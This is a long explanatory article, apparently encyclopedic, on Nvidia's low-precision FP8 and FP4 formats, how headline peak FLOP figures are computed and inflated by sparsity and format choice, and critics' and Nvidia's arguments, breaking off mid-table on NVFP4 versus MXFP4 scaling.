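# Nvidia's FP8 and FP4 roadmap and the dispute over headline FLOP figures

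## Low-precision arithmetic, peak figures and Hopper's FP8 engine (2022)

Nvidia designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which companies train and run most large AI models. Since 2022 its data-centre chips have moved to shorter numbers for AI arithmetic, with eight bits on Hopper (the H100's generation) and four on the next two generations, Blackwell and Rubin. Shorter numbers allow more operations per second, and Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the resulting peak speeds first in keynotes and specifications. Critics, including the research firm SemiAnalysis, object that these headline figures mix number formats and count multiplications the chip skips.

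The figures are in petaflops (PFLOPS). One petaflops is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second on fractional numbers, and a teraflops (TFLOPS) is a thousandth of that.

### Floating-point formats

A computer stores a fractional number in a kind of scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, a group of exponent bits picks a power of two, and the remaining fraction bits (the mantissa) fix a point between that power and the next. With e for the stored exponent, f for the stored fraction and m for the number of fraction bits, an ordinary value is

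±(1 + f / 2^m) × 2^(e − bias)

where the bias is a constant that allows negative exponents. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give finer steps.

*Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine*, Nvidia's programmers' guide, uses 0.3952 as a sample value. The 8-bit format E4M3 has four exponent bits, three fraction bits and an exponent bias of 7. Its closest value to the sample has a stored exponent e = 5 and fraction f = 5, which gives (1 + 5/8) × 2^−2 = 0.40625. E5M2, the other 8-bit format, has one more exponent bit and one fewer fraction bit, so it represents the sample less accurately but covers a much wider range.

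| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Closest to 0.3952 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.3953 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.3945 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.4063 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.3750 |

FP16 and BF16 have long been the standard formats for training AI models. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), written by engineers at Nvidia, Arm and Intel, proposed two 8-bit formats, E4M3 and E5M2. E4M3 departs from the usual floating-point conventions by leaving out infinity. This frees bit patterns for seven more magnitudes and raises the largest value from 240 to 448.

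Wang and Kanwar (2019) explained in *BFloat16*, their account of Google's AI chips, that the area of a multiplier grows with the square of the mantissa width, so a BF16 multiplier takes about half the area of an FP16 one and an eighth of a 32-bit one. In practice, halving the bits roughly doubles the number of multiplications a given area can do, and the H100 runs FP8 at exactly twice the BF16 rate. By the square rule, E4M3 should more than double BF16's rate for the same area, but the circuits that add up the products and carry numbers to the multipliers shrink more slowly than the multipliers do.

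Halving the bits also halves the data to move. The H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia's product page. A model with 30 billion weights, the numbers it learned in training, fills 60 gigabytes in BF16. Reading them all once takes about 18 milliseconds in BF16 and about 9 in FP8. This matters most when a finished model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Memory bandwidth tends to limit speed in that phase, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark*, so the smaller format helps even if the multipliers are idle half the time.

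### How to compute a peak figure

The Tensor Core is the part of an Nvidia GPU that multiplies matrices, where nearly all AI arithmetic takes place. Its basic step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum, which counts as two operations. The peak is therefore

Tensor Cores × multiply-adds per clock × 2 × clock speed.

The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, has a peak of 432 × 256 × 2 × 1.41 GHz, or 312 TFLOPS, in 16-bit formats. The online reference note *Peak FLOPS* calculates the H100's peak the same way, as 528 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 GHz, or 989 TFLOPS.

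Peak figures are calculated without any measurement, and every factor assumes the best case. For example, in its guide to the A100's architecture, Nvidia (2020) based the peak rates on the boost clock, 1,410 MHz. For HPL, the linear-algebra test used to rank supercomputers, the company instead used the clock that the chip can sustain at its power limit, 1,305 MHz according to *Peak FLOPS*. The lower clock alone reduces the peak from 312 TFLOPS to 289.

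The larger loss comes from Tensor Cores sitting idle while they wait for memory, for data from other GPUs, or for the steps of a model that are not matrix multiplications. One such step is softmax, which turns scores into proportions inside a model's attention layers. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) estimate in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that softmax on Hopper takes half as many clock cycles as the attention layer's matrix multiplications in BF16, and just as many in FP8, because FP8 halves the time for the multiplications but does not speed up softmax. If the two steps ran one after the other, FP8 would speed up the layer by 1.5 times instead of 2. Programmers overlap the steps to recover part of the difference, but never all of it.

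Software determines how much of the peak a program reaches. In SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025), H100s training a model of GPT-3's size (175 billion parameters) in BF16 went from 34% of peak in January 2024 to 54% in December, on the same hardware. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) tested AMD's rival MI300X for five months and concluded in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* that its paper specifications did not represent its real-world performance either.

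### Dense and sparse figures

All the figures so far are dense, meaning they assume the chip multiplies every value. Nvidia's specifications also list a sparse figure, exactly twice as high, which relies on a feature introduced with the A100.

Many of a trained model's weights contribute little, and engineers can set them to zero. Under 2:4 sparsity, they set two weights in every group of four to zero, and the chip stores only the other two and their positions. For example, if the weights are 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.4 and the inputs are 2, 5, 1 and 3, a dense calculation uses four multiplications to get 1.8 + 0 + 0 − 1.2 = 0.6. A sparse calculation gets the same result with two multiplications, using only the first and fourth inputs. The Tensor Core processes the group in half the time, and Nvidia counts all four multiplications, so the quoted speed doubles even though the chip does no more arithmetic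 per second.

The doubling is real for a model that fits the pattern, but making a model fit takes work. Nvidia's recipe is to train the model densely, prune it, and then train the remaining weights further. The company reported virtually no loss of accuracy across dozens of networks during inference (running a finished model). Sparsity would save time in training only if the zeros were in place early on, and in 2020 Nvidia called methods for this an active area of research. Nvidia (2021) also acknowledges in its A100 datasheet that sparsity benefits inference more readily than training. Patel and his co-authors described 2:4 sparsity as something "which no one uses" and called its inclusion in the headline figures the first rule of "Jensen math".

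### The Transformer Engine

An eight-bit format can represent few distinct values, so Hopper includes the Transformer Engine, hardware and software that run parts of a model in FP8 and keep the values in range. Nvidia (2022) described it as choosing between FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic for each layer. In the software library, the programmer marks a region of the model and picks a recipe, and the library converts inputs to FP8 for the operations that tolerate it, mainly matrix multiplications.

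The standard recipe uses E4M3 for weights and activations (the intermediate values a model computes from its input) because both need precision more than range. It uses E5M2 for gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, because they vary far more in size and are less affected by coarse rounding.

Neither layout can hold every tensor (array of numbers) in a model at once. Micikevicius and colleagues showed this on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained in BF16. When they converted only the inputs of the matrix multiplications to E4M3, several settings of one common scale preserved the model's quality. When they also converted the connections that carry values past each layer, no setting did. At the standard setting, perplexity, a measure of a language model's error, rose from 10.19 to 12.59.

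Each tensor gets its own scale factor, chosen so that the tensor's largest value maps to the top of the FP8 range. The software divides all values by this factor before conversion and multiplies by it afterwards. (Nvidia's documentation defines the factor as the reciprocal, which is equivalent.) If the largest activation is 12, the factor is 12/448, or about 0.027. An activation of 0.0005 would round to zero in plain E4M3. After division it becomes 0.0187, which E4M3 stores as 0.0195, and multiplying back gives 0.00052.

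Finding the largest value takes time, though, because the software would have to write out the whole tensor in higher precision, search it, and then read it again to convert it. The Transformer Engine's original recipe avoids this extra pass. Nvidia's *FP8 Delayed Scaling* explains that the recipe keeps the maxima from recent training steps, 1,024 of them by default, and derives the scale factor from the largest. If a value suddenly exceeds that maximum, the conversion can clip it. For example, if the largest value in the history is 12, a new value of 15 comes back as 12. The new maximum then enters the history and corrects the scale factor for later steps.

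The Tensor Core multiplies the FP8 values and adds the products at higher precision. Scale factors are applied only once per sum, so the extra work is spread over hundreds or thousands of multiplications. Nvidia's documents list the same peak speed for 16-bit and 32-bit accumulators, the registers that hold the running sums.

### From the A100 to the H100

A reader comparing two generations has to account for both doublings. Nvidia's A100 datasheet lists both dense and sparse BF16 figures, 312 and 624 TFLOPS. Its H100 product page lists only the sparse figures, 1,979 TFLOPS in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8, each marked with an asterisk.

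| TFLOPS | A100 | H100 | H100 against A100's dense BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 dense | 312 | 989 | 3.2 times |
| BF16 sparse | 624 | 1,979 | 6.3 times |
| FP8 dense | none | 1,979 | 6.3 times |
| FP8 sparse | none | 3,958 | 12.7 times |

The H100's peak throughput is 3.2 times the A100's when both are measured with the same number format and sparsity setting. The most flattering comparison gives 12.7 times, because it uses the H100's figure for a smaller format with sparsity, each of which doubles the peak.

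In their 2022 architecture guide, Nvidia's engineers gave speedups of 3.2 times for equal formats and about 6 times for FP8 against FP16, both dense, rather than 12.7 times. They attributed the second figure to 22% more processor blocks, a doubling of each block's speed, a further doubling from FP8, and a clock about 1.3 times as high. For whole systems, however, Nvidia's H100 whitepaper advertised sparse FP8 peaks of 32 PFLOPS for a board of eight GPUs and one exaflops (1,000 PFLOPS) for a cluster of 256. The same cluster's peak in dense BF16 is 253 PFLOPS.

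The two doublings deserve different treatment because the one from sparsity applies only to pruned models, while the one from FP8 applies to any model that stays accurate enough at eight-bit precision. In 2022 it was still an open question whether models could be trained at that precision.

### Does training work in FP8?

The first evidence for the FP8 formats came from a simulation. Micikevicius and colleagues trained models with the inputs of every matrix multiplication rounded to values that FP8 can represent, while the arithmetic ran in 16-bit formats. They changed none of the training settings. Results for image, translation and language models stayed within the usual variation between runs, except for MobileNet v2, a small image network. The largest language model, with 175 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 6.68, compared with 6.65 for BF16. The comparison was made at 75%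 of training because the BF16 run had not finished. The simulation was good evidence for the formats, but it could not test Hopper's own adders.

More than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the first large model trained this way on real FP8 hardware. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model on 14.8 trillion tokens using H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek ran the three matrix multiplications of each linear layer in FP8: one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass that computes gradients. It kept attention, normalisation, the input and output layers, and a master copy of the weights in BF16 or 32-bit precision.

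DeepSeek dropped much of Nvidia's recipe. With one scale factor per tensor, a single outlier pushes all the ordinary values towards zero. DeepSeek instead gave each run of 128 activations and each 128-by-128 block of weights its own factor. Values within these small groups differ less in size, so E4M3 was enough everywhere, including for gradients. DeepSeek also computed each factor from current values instead of past ones.

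To check the result, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both formats, on about a trillion tokens each. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper on the same work, gives their sizes as 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. The difference in loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, stayed below 0.25%, which DeepSeek considered within the range of random variation in training. DeepSeek reported no such comparison for the full model, which would have required a second full training run.

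The report also criticizes Hopper's hardware. According to DeepSeek, the Tensor Cores align 32 products at a time to the largest and keep only the top 14 bits of each, so a product about 16,000 times smaller than the largest is lost. In a test that summed 4,096 products at a time, the error reached nearly 2%. Nvidia describes the accumulators as 32-bit. Both accounts can be true if the register has 32 bits but the adder in front of it uses fewer. To reduce the error, DeepSeek moved the partial sums out of the Tensor Cores after every 128 products and added them at full 32-bit precision on the GPU's general-purpose units. It called this "merely a compromise", because moving data so often slows the computation, and asked for better accumulation and built-in support for small groups. Nvidia had already announced support for small groups in Blackwell, where it matters even more for four-bit formats.

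DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks to manage traffic between GPUs, leaving their Tensor Cores almost unused. This made about 15% of the chip's peak throughput unavailable for matrix arithmetic.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* states that no open large model had been trained with FP8 before DeepSeek-V3, although Nvidia's software had long supported it. *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls DeepSeek-V3 the first success at industrial scale. Companies that keep their training methods private may have used FP8 at that scale earlier.

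*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), in a version revised after DeepSeek's release, argues that DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own matrix routines if earlier FP8 schemes had been stable enough to save money. It also argues that new schemes should be shown to match BF16 outside the familiar architectures and settings. DeepSeek's tests on two models of its own design do not meet that standard, but they do show that one careful team could make FP8 work on Hopper with considerable effort.

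Since then FP8 has become an ordinary option. In *AMD Advancing AI*, SemiAnalysis expected developers to train in BF16 and FP8 and to keep the smaller formats for inference. In *FP8 training for Flux models*, AMD's guide to training image generators on its own chips, users turn on FP8 with a line in a configuration file and choose between delayed scaling and block-wise scaling factors. Few developers publish the details of their training, so it is hard to tell how many of the largest models are now trained in FP8.

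In the SemiAnalysis benchmarks of the GPT-3-sized model, FP8 utilisation rose from 29.5% to 39.5% over 2024. If that is a share of the dense FP8 peak, the H100 ended the year at about 530 TFLOPS in BF16 and 780 in FP8, a fifth of the 3,958 on the product page. That made training about 1.5 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, down from 1.7 times in January, because the BF16 software had improved more.

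## Blackwell's FP4, Huang's thousandfold claims and the critics' arithmetic

In March 2024, before DeepSeek published its FP8 results, Huang announced Blackwell, the successor to Hopper, at Nvidia's GTC conference. Blackwell introduced a shorter, 4-bit format called FP4 and had a peak of 20 PFLOPS per GPU, compared with a highest figure of about 4 PFLOPS for the H100.

### What Blackwell added

An FP4 number has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit. It can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these, which makes 15 values. With so few values, one scale factor for a whole tensor works badly. If the largest value in the tensor is 12, the factor is 12/6 = 2, and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero. If 0.4 instead shares a factor only with a few neighbours, the largest of which is 0.9, the factor is 0.15. The value becomes 2.67, FP4 stores it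 as 3, and multiplying back gives 0.45. Blackwell's Tensor Cores directly support such scale factors for small groups.

A second-generation Transformer Engine manages the formats. In the keynote, according to a transcript published by the blogger Ernest Chiang, Huang said the engine automatically rescales numbers and moves them to lower precision wherever it can. Blackwell also added a 6-bit format, FP6, which runs at the same speed as FP8 and saves only memory and bandwidth. FP4 also doubles the speed of arithmetic compared with FP8.

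Blackwell is also twice as large as Hopper. Chipmaking machines can print a die (a single piece of silicon) of only about 800 square millimetres, and Hopper already fills that area. Blackwell joins two such dies with a link of 10 terabytes per second, and software treats the pair as one GPU. As Patel, Xie and Tseng (2024) noted in *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200*, Nvidia stayed on Hopper's 4-nanometre process because of problems with the first 3-nanometre one, so it had to double the silicon to get more transistors.

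| PFLOPS per GPU | H100 dense | H100 sparse | Blackwell dense | Blackwell sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 2.5 | 5 |
| FP8 | 1.98 | 3.96 | 5 | 10 |
| FP4 | none | none | 10 | 20 |

The Blackwell columns apply to the fastest version, the liquid-cooled GB200. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives dense BF16 peaks of 2.5 PFLOPS for the GB200, 2.25 for the air-cooled B200 and 1.75 for the B100, which had to fit the 700-watt servers built for the H100. The B100's sparse FP4 peak is therefore 14 PFLOPS, compared with 20 for the GB200. Later sources sometimes quote the dense figure without saying so. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*, for example, lists the B200 at 10 petaflops in FP4.

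Huang said Blackwell was 2.5 times faster than Hopper in FP8 for training and five times faster at generating tokens. The first figure compares FP8 performance on both chips, and the ratio is the same in BF16. The second compares Blackwell's FP4 performance with Hopper's FP8 performance.

Each Blackwell die is only 1.26 times as fast as an H100 in either of these formats. Patel and Nishball calculated that the air-cooled B200 gained 14% per unit of silicon area, which they called "hardly what one would expect from a brand-new architecture". The GB200 did better on power, with 47% more BF16 operations per watt than the H100.

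### Huang's long-run multiples

At GTC in 2024 Huang also said that Nvidia had increased computation 1,000-fold in eight years. He contrasted this with Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, which he said gave a tenfold increase every five years in the heyday of the PC. That rate gives about a 40-fold increase over eight years. In June, at the Computex trade show in Taipei, he repeated the claim while showing a chart of what he called "AI FLOPS". IoT World Today reported the chart's per-GPU endpoints as 19 TFLOPS for the Pascal generation of 2016 and 20,000 TFLOPS for Blackwell.

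At the same event, according to Chiang's transcript in *Think in Context*, Huang said that Nvidia had cut the cost of computing by a million times in ten years "in one particular algorithm", which he did not name. A year later, at London Tech Week, he gave the figure without that qualification: "In the last 10 years, AI has advanced 1 million times."

Tom's Hardware's *In the last 10 years, AI has advanced 1 million times* pointed out that Huang did not explain whether he meant software or hardware. Looking for a basis for the claim, the article compared Pascal's 19 TFLOPS with Blackwell's 20,000, but it mistakenly printed the gain as 20,000 times when the ratio is about 1,050. It warned that the comparison was not exactly like for like and suggested that much larger systems might account for the rest. A thousandfold gain per chip does become a millionfold gain with a thousand times as many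 chips.

The largest multiple appeared in a film that Nvidia showed during its GTC keynote in March 2026. According to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026), Huang's narration starts with the DGX-1 of April 2016, which had eight Pascal GPUs and 170 TFLOPS. It ends with the new Vera Rubin platform and "40 million times more compute in just ten years".

One Vera Rubin rack, with 72 GPUs, has a stated peak of 3.6 exaflops. That is about 21,000 times the DGX-1's peak, so a 40-million-fold increase would take about 1,900 racks, or 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia did not show its calculation, but the claim appears to compare a single computer with a very large data centre. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* put the multiple in a headline next to the memory and speed of a single Rubin GPU, so a reader could easily mistake it for a gain per chip.

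Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, separated the two kinds of growth more clearly in his talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). He said that the computation needed to train a leading model had grown 10-million-fold since 2012. A single GPU had become 5,000 times faster, and running many GPUs in parallel accounted for the remaining factor of 2,000.

The same breakdown applies to Huang's system-level claims. At Computex he said the new 72-GPU rack had 45 times the AI FLOPS of the previous eight-GPU system and used ten times the power. The rack has nine times as many GPUs, and the remaining factor of five comes from comparing the new two-die GPU at FP4 with the older GPU at FP8.

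| Comparison | Total gain | Per GPU | From more GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pascal GPU to one Blackwell | 1,053 | 1,053 | none |
| Eight-GPU Hopper system to Blackwell rack | 45 | 5 | 9 |
| Computation to train a leading model since 2012 | 10 million | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| DGX-1 to Vera Rubin platform | 40 million | about 2,350 | about 17,000 |

The last row is an inference from the peak figures of the DGX-1 and the Vera Rubin rack.

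### Taking the thousandfold gain apart

Pascal's 19 TFLOPS is a 16-bit figure, and the chip had no sparsity feature. Blackwell's 20,000 is a sparse FP4 figure. The ratio therefore splits into

20,000 / 19 = 1,053 = 2 (sparsity) × 4 (16 bits to 4) × 131.6 (everything else).

The last factor is the ratio of the two chips' dense 16-bit peaks, 2,500 and 19 TFLOPS. The Next Platform's report on the Computex keynote, *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024), did part of this calculation. It divided by four to account for the smaller format and got 263, but did not correct for sparsity.

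The second die accounts for another factor of two, leaving a gain of about 66 times per die. The figures for earlier chips show when that gain arrived. The V100's 125 TFLOPS comes from the slides for Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a 2023 talk by Dally.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit TFLOPS per die | Gain over the previous chip |
|---|---|---|
| P100 (Pascal, 2016) | 19 | |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 6.6 times |
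| A100 (2020) | 312 | 2.5 times |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 3.2 times |
| Blackwell (2024) | 1,250 | 1.3 times |

The largest step came with the V100, the first Nvidia chip with Tensor Cores, and the smallest with Blackwell. Most of the growth in the headline figure from Hopper to Blackwell came from the second die and the move to FP4.

The total also depends on which versions of the chips are compared. The DGX-1's 170 TFLOPS works out to 21 per GPU, not 19, which lowers the thousandfold gain to about 940-fold. Using the B100 as the endpoint and keeping Pascal at 19 gives about 740-fold. Both choices matter less than format and sparsity, which together account for a factor of eight.

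The remaining 132-fold gain in eight years is still more than three times what Huang's version of Moore's law would give, and even the 66-fold gain per die is well ahead of it. The Next Platform estimated that the throughput of ordinary processors grew four- to fivefold over a similar period. It also estimated that the price of a GPU had risen 7.5-fold, from about $5,000 for a P100 to between $35,000 and $40,000 for a Blackwell. At those prices, dense 16-bit throughput per dollar rose about 18-fold.

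### "Jensen math" and mixed formats

Huang jokes about his own arithmetic. At Computex he worked out that adding GPUs to a computer gives 100 times the speed for 1.5 times the cost, called the result "not accurate" but "correct", and named the method "CEO math". SemiAnalysis has a less affectionate name for Nvidia's conventions. In March 2025 Patel and colleagues listed three rules of "Jensen math":

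- Nvidia quotes headline FLOPs with 2:4 sparsity.
- It adds up both directions of a connection. NVLink, which connects the GPUs, carries 900 gigabytes per second each way on Blackwell, and Nvidia quotes 1.8 terabytes. Network engineers normally quote one direction.
- It counts dies as GPUs. Nvidia planned to call the first Rubin rack NVL144, although the rack has 72 GPU packages, the same number as Blackwell's NVL72.

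Only the sparsity rule changes a system's total FLOP figure. Counting each die as a GPU makes the system sound larger, but it would halve the speed per "GPU". Nvidia has since dropped the die-counting rule, and in the 2026 keynote it again described the Rubin rack as an NVLink 72 system.

None of the three rules is about number formats, but SemiAnalysis had criticized Nvidia's use of them a year earlier. Nvidia had claimed that the GB200 rack was up to 30 times as fast as the H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) at running a model of GPT-4's size. Patel and Nishball found that Nvidia had run the GB200 in FP4 and the H200 in FP8. They wrote that Nvidia had "intentionally handicapped" the older chip, and called the differences in quantization (converting a model to fewer bits) "unfair".

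Hopper has no FP4 arithmetic, but it can still benefit from FP4 models by storing the weights in four bits, reading them from memory in half the time FP8 takes, and converting them to FP8 just before multiplying. Patel and Nishball argue that the power saved on memory traffic offsets the conversion overhead, so they assume the H100 runs such a model at its full FP8 speed. A fair comparison would have given the H200 the same benefit from FP4 weights.

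Patel and Nishball also objected to the baseline in Nvidia's chart, an H200 system that split every layer of the model across 64 GPUs. Only eight H200s share a fast NVLink connection, so most of the traffic had to cross a much slower network. They called this the worst possible way to split the work on that chip. They accepted that the scenario was realistic, apart from the formats, but thought it unrepresentative of the market. Much of the 30-fold gain therefore came from connecting 72 GPUs at full speed, which is a real advantage of the rack but doesn't make each chip faster.

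Huang mixed formats in another comparison at the Blackwell launch. He called the system the first exaflops machine in a single rack and said only two or three exaflops machines existed in the world. Those were supercomputers that reached an exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic. The rack's 1.4 exaflops is the combined sparse FP4 peak of its 72 Blackwell GPUs, and its dense BF16 peak is 0.18 exaflops.

### Nvidia's case

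Nvidia openly acknowledges that shorter numbers account for much of the gain, and presents them as one of its main engineering achievements. At the Blackwell launch, Huang said the new Transformer Engine was "not just about the fact that we designed a smaller ALU" (arithmetic unit). In his account, the hard part is knowing when low precision is safe in a calculation that runs on thousands of GPUs for weeks and still has to converge.

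Dally has published the most detailed version of this argument. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's account of Dally's 2023 talk, Merritt reports a thousandfold gain in inference speed per GPU over ten years and names number formats as the largest contributor. Dally extended the breakdown to Blackwell in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024).

| Source of the gain | From 2012 to the H100 | From 2012 to Blackwell |
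|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Second die | none | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The comparison starts with the K20X, a chip Nvidia designed for graphics and scientific computing, which ran neural networks in 32-bit arithmetic at about 4 TFLOPS. Dally rounds the total gain from the K20X to Blackwell up to 5,000-fold.

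The factor for complex instructions reflects the energy a GPU uses to fetch and decode each instruction and collect its inputs, about 30 picojoules in Dally's example. A single 16-bit multiply-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so almost all the energy is overhead. The V100's matrix instruction does 128 operations for 110 picojoules, plus the same 30 of overhead. The energy per operation falls from about 16 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of 14, which is close to the 12.5 in the table.

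Dally credits number formats with a factor of 32, which is more than the peak figures alone would suggest. On any one of these chips, halving the bits doubles the peak speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 should give a factor of eight. Dally counts a factor of four for each of the first two halvings, because the energy of a multiplication falls with the square of the width and designers can use the savings for more multipliers. By his count, the step from 16 bits to 4 gives a factor of eight, rather than the four in The Next Platform's calculation, and the unexplained remainder of the thousandfold gain falls from 132 to 66.

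Making four bits usable also took research. In the NUS talk, Dally gave the example of weights between −0.8 and 0.8, most of them near zero. If 16 evenly spaced levels cover the whole range, they are about 0.11 apart. If the software clips everything beyond ±0.2, the spacing shrinks to about 0.03. The few large weights are then wrong, but the many small ones are much more accurate. Dally said that at the best clipping point, four bits are almost as good as six. Scale factors for small groups of values add roughly another bit of precision.

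This is a good answer to the suggestion that a smaller format only relabels the same hardware. A customer whose model stays accurate in FP4 gets four times as many multiplications per second from a Blackwell as in BF16. The answer is weaker on the other factors. Dally's table includes the full doubling for sparsity, which SemiAnalysis says nobody uses, though he is frank about counting two dies as one GPU, saying "we kind of cheated a little bit". His slides put the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250 times, a quarter of the gain in speed, so a GPU at peak now draws about four times as much power as in 2012.

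The breakdown also does not address the critics' complaint about presentation. Dally lists the factors one by one for audiences of engineers, but Huang gives only their product in his keynote, so his audience cannot tell that a factor of eight depends on running a pruned model in four bits.

Benchmarks partly support Nvidia on how much customers gain in practice. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100* compares the two chips running DeepSeek's reasoning model. When each user receives 45 tokens per second, the B200 produces 5,215 tokens per second per chip and the H100 produces 739, a ratio of 7.1. At 71 tokens per second per user, the ratio is 10. Both ratios exceed the fivefold difference between the chips' headline peaks. A likely reason is memory, which peak FLOP figures don't measure. In FP8, the model's 671 billion weights don't fit in the memory of eight H100s, and the B200 has more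 than twice the H100's memory capacity and bandwidth.

Huang promoted such results in his 2026 keynote. He recalled claiming that the Blackwell rack would produce 35 times as many tokens per watt as Hopper, and said that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had then accused him of "sandbagging" because the measured gain was 50 times.

### Total processing performance

The US government needed a measure of chip speed that companies could not inflate or deflate by their choice of format. The Commerce Department's export controls on AI chips use total processing performance, which is the peak number of dense operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Sparsity does not raise the score, because only dense operations count. The H100 is twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, but each operation uses half as many bits, so its score is the same apart from rounding (989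 × 16 = 15,824 in BF16 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in FP8).

| Chip | Calculation | Score | Against Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 19 × 16 | 304 | 1 |
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 52 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 10,000 × 4 | 40,000 | 132 |

Blackwell's score is 132 times Pascal's and 2.5 times the H100's, the same ratios as in dense 16-bit arithmetic.

The measure is too strict for a buyer who will run models in FP4, because it doesn't count the extra multiplications as a gain. It also leaves out memory, which probably explains much of the B200's lead on DeepSeek's model. But 132 is a better figure than 1,000 for comparing the chips' raw arithmetic across generations.

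## Blackwell Ultra, NVFP4 and whether models can be trained in four bits

Blackwell Ultra, which Nvidia introduced in 2025, is a revision of Blackwell for customers who run models in four bits. It has the same two-die design, manufacturing process and transistor count. Its dense FP4 peak is 15 PFLOPS, 50% higher than Blackwell's, while its FP8 and BF16 peaks are unchanged.

### What Nvidia traded for more FP4

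Much of the space came from removing units for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and AI models do not. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia replaced many of these units with FP4 and FP6 units. Nvidia lists 2,880 TFLOPS of 64-bit arithmetic for the 72 Blackwell GPUs in a GB200 rack, and 100 TFLOPS for the 72 Blackwell Ultras in a GB300 rack.

| Per GPU | Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra |
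|---|---|---|
| FP4 dense | 10 PFLOPS | 15 PFLOPS |
| FP4 sparse | 20 PFLOPS | 20 PFLOPS |
| FP8 dense | 5 PFLOPS | 5 PFLOPS |
| 64-bit | 40 TFLOPS | 1.4 TFLOPS |
| Exponentials per second | 5 trillion | 10.7 trillion |
| Memory | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| Maximum power | 1,200 W | 1,400 W |

The faster exponentials are for the softmax step in attention layers.

The sparse FP4 figure did not change. On every earlier chip with 2:4 sparsity, the sparse figure was exactly twice the dense one, but on Blackwell Ultra it is only a third higher. Nvidia gave up silicon to speed up dense FP4 but not sparse FP4, which would be an odd choice if many customers ran sparse models. This supports SemiAnalysis' view that hardly anyone uses sparsity, although Nvidia still lists the feature.

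Nvidia switched to leading with the dense FP4 figure for Blackwell Ultra, whose sparse FP4 peak is no higher than Blackwell's. Its technical introduction to the chip called the dense peak of 15 PFLOPS 7.5 times Hopper's speed, comparing it with Hopper's dense FP8 peak of 2 PFLOPS. The same comparison using sparse peaks gives a ratio of only 5. The GB300 page still lists a sparse figure for the rack's FP8 speed, 720 PFLOPS, below a dense FP4 figure of 1,080 PFLOPS. Comparing the two suggests that FP4 is 1.5 times as fast as FP8, when the dense ratio is 3.

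### The NVFP4 format

The extra speed is useful only if models stay accurate in four bits. Nvidia's format for this, NVFP4, runs on both Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* (2025) explains that each value is stored as one of the 15 standard FP4 numbers, which run from −6 to 6. Every 16 neighbouring values share a scale factor in the 8-bit E4M3 format, and the whole tensor has another in 32 bits. Each block takes 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per value.

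The tensor-wide factor is there because E4M3 has a limited range. It shifts all the block factors so that the largest one lands on 448, the top of that range. The conversion has three steps:

1. Find the largest value in the tensor and divide it by 6 × 448 = 2,688. The result is the tensor factor.
2. In each block, divide the largest value by 6 and then by the tensor factor, and round the result to E4M3. This is the block factor.
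3. Divide every value in the block by the product of the two factors, and round to the nearest FP4 number.

During a matrix multiplication, the Tensor Core sums the products within a block and multiplies that partial sum by the block factors of both inputs. The tensor factors are applied once, at the end.

MXFP4, the open industry format, has blocks of 32 values and scale factors that are powers of two, and it needs only 4.25 bits per value. The scale factors range from 2^−127 to 2^127, so the format needs no tensor factor. But the scale factors are coarse, and if the ideal one lies between two powers of two, the software has to round it. Nvidia usually rounds up, because rounding down can clip the largest value in the block.

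Suppose a tensor's largest value is 12 and one block holds 3.3, −2.2, 0.8 and 0.2. (A real block has 16 or 32 values.) The ideal scale factor is 3.3/6 = 0.55. In NVFP4, the tensor factor is 12/2,688 = 0.00446, and 0.55 is 123.2 times that. The nearest E4M3 number is 120, so the actual factor is 120 × 0.00446 = 0.536. In MXFP4, 0.55 rounds up to 1.

| Original | Stored in NVFP4 | Restored | Error | Stored in MXFP4 | Restored | Error |
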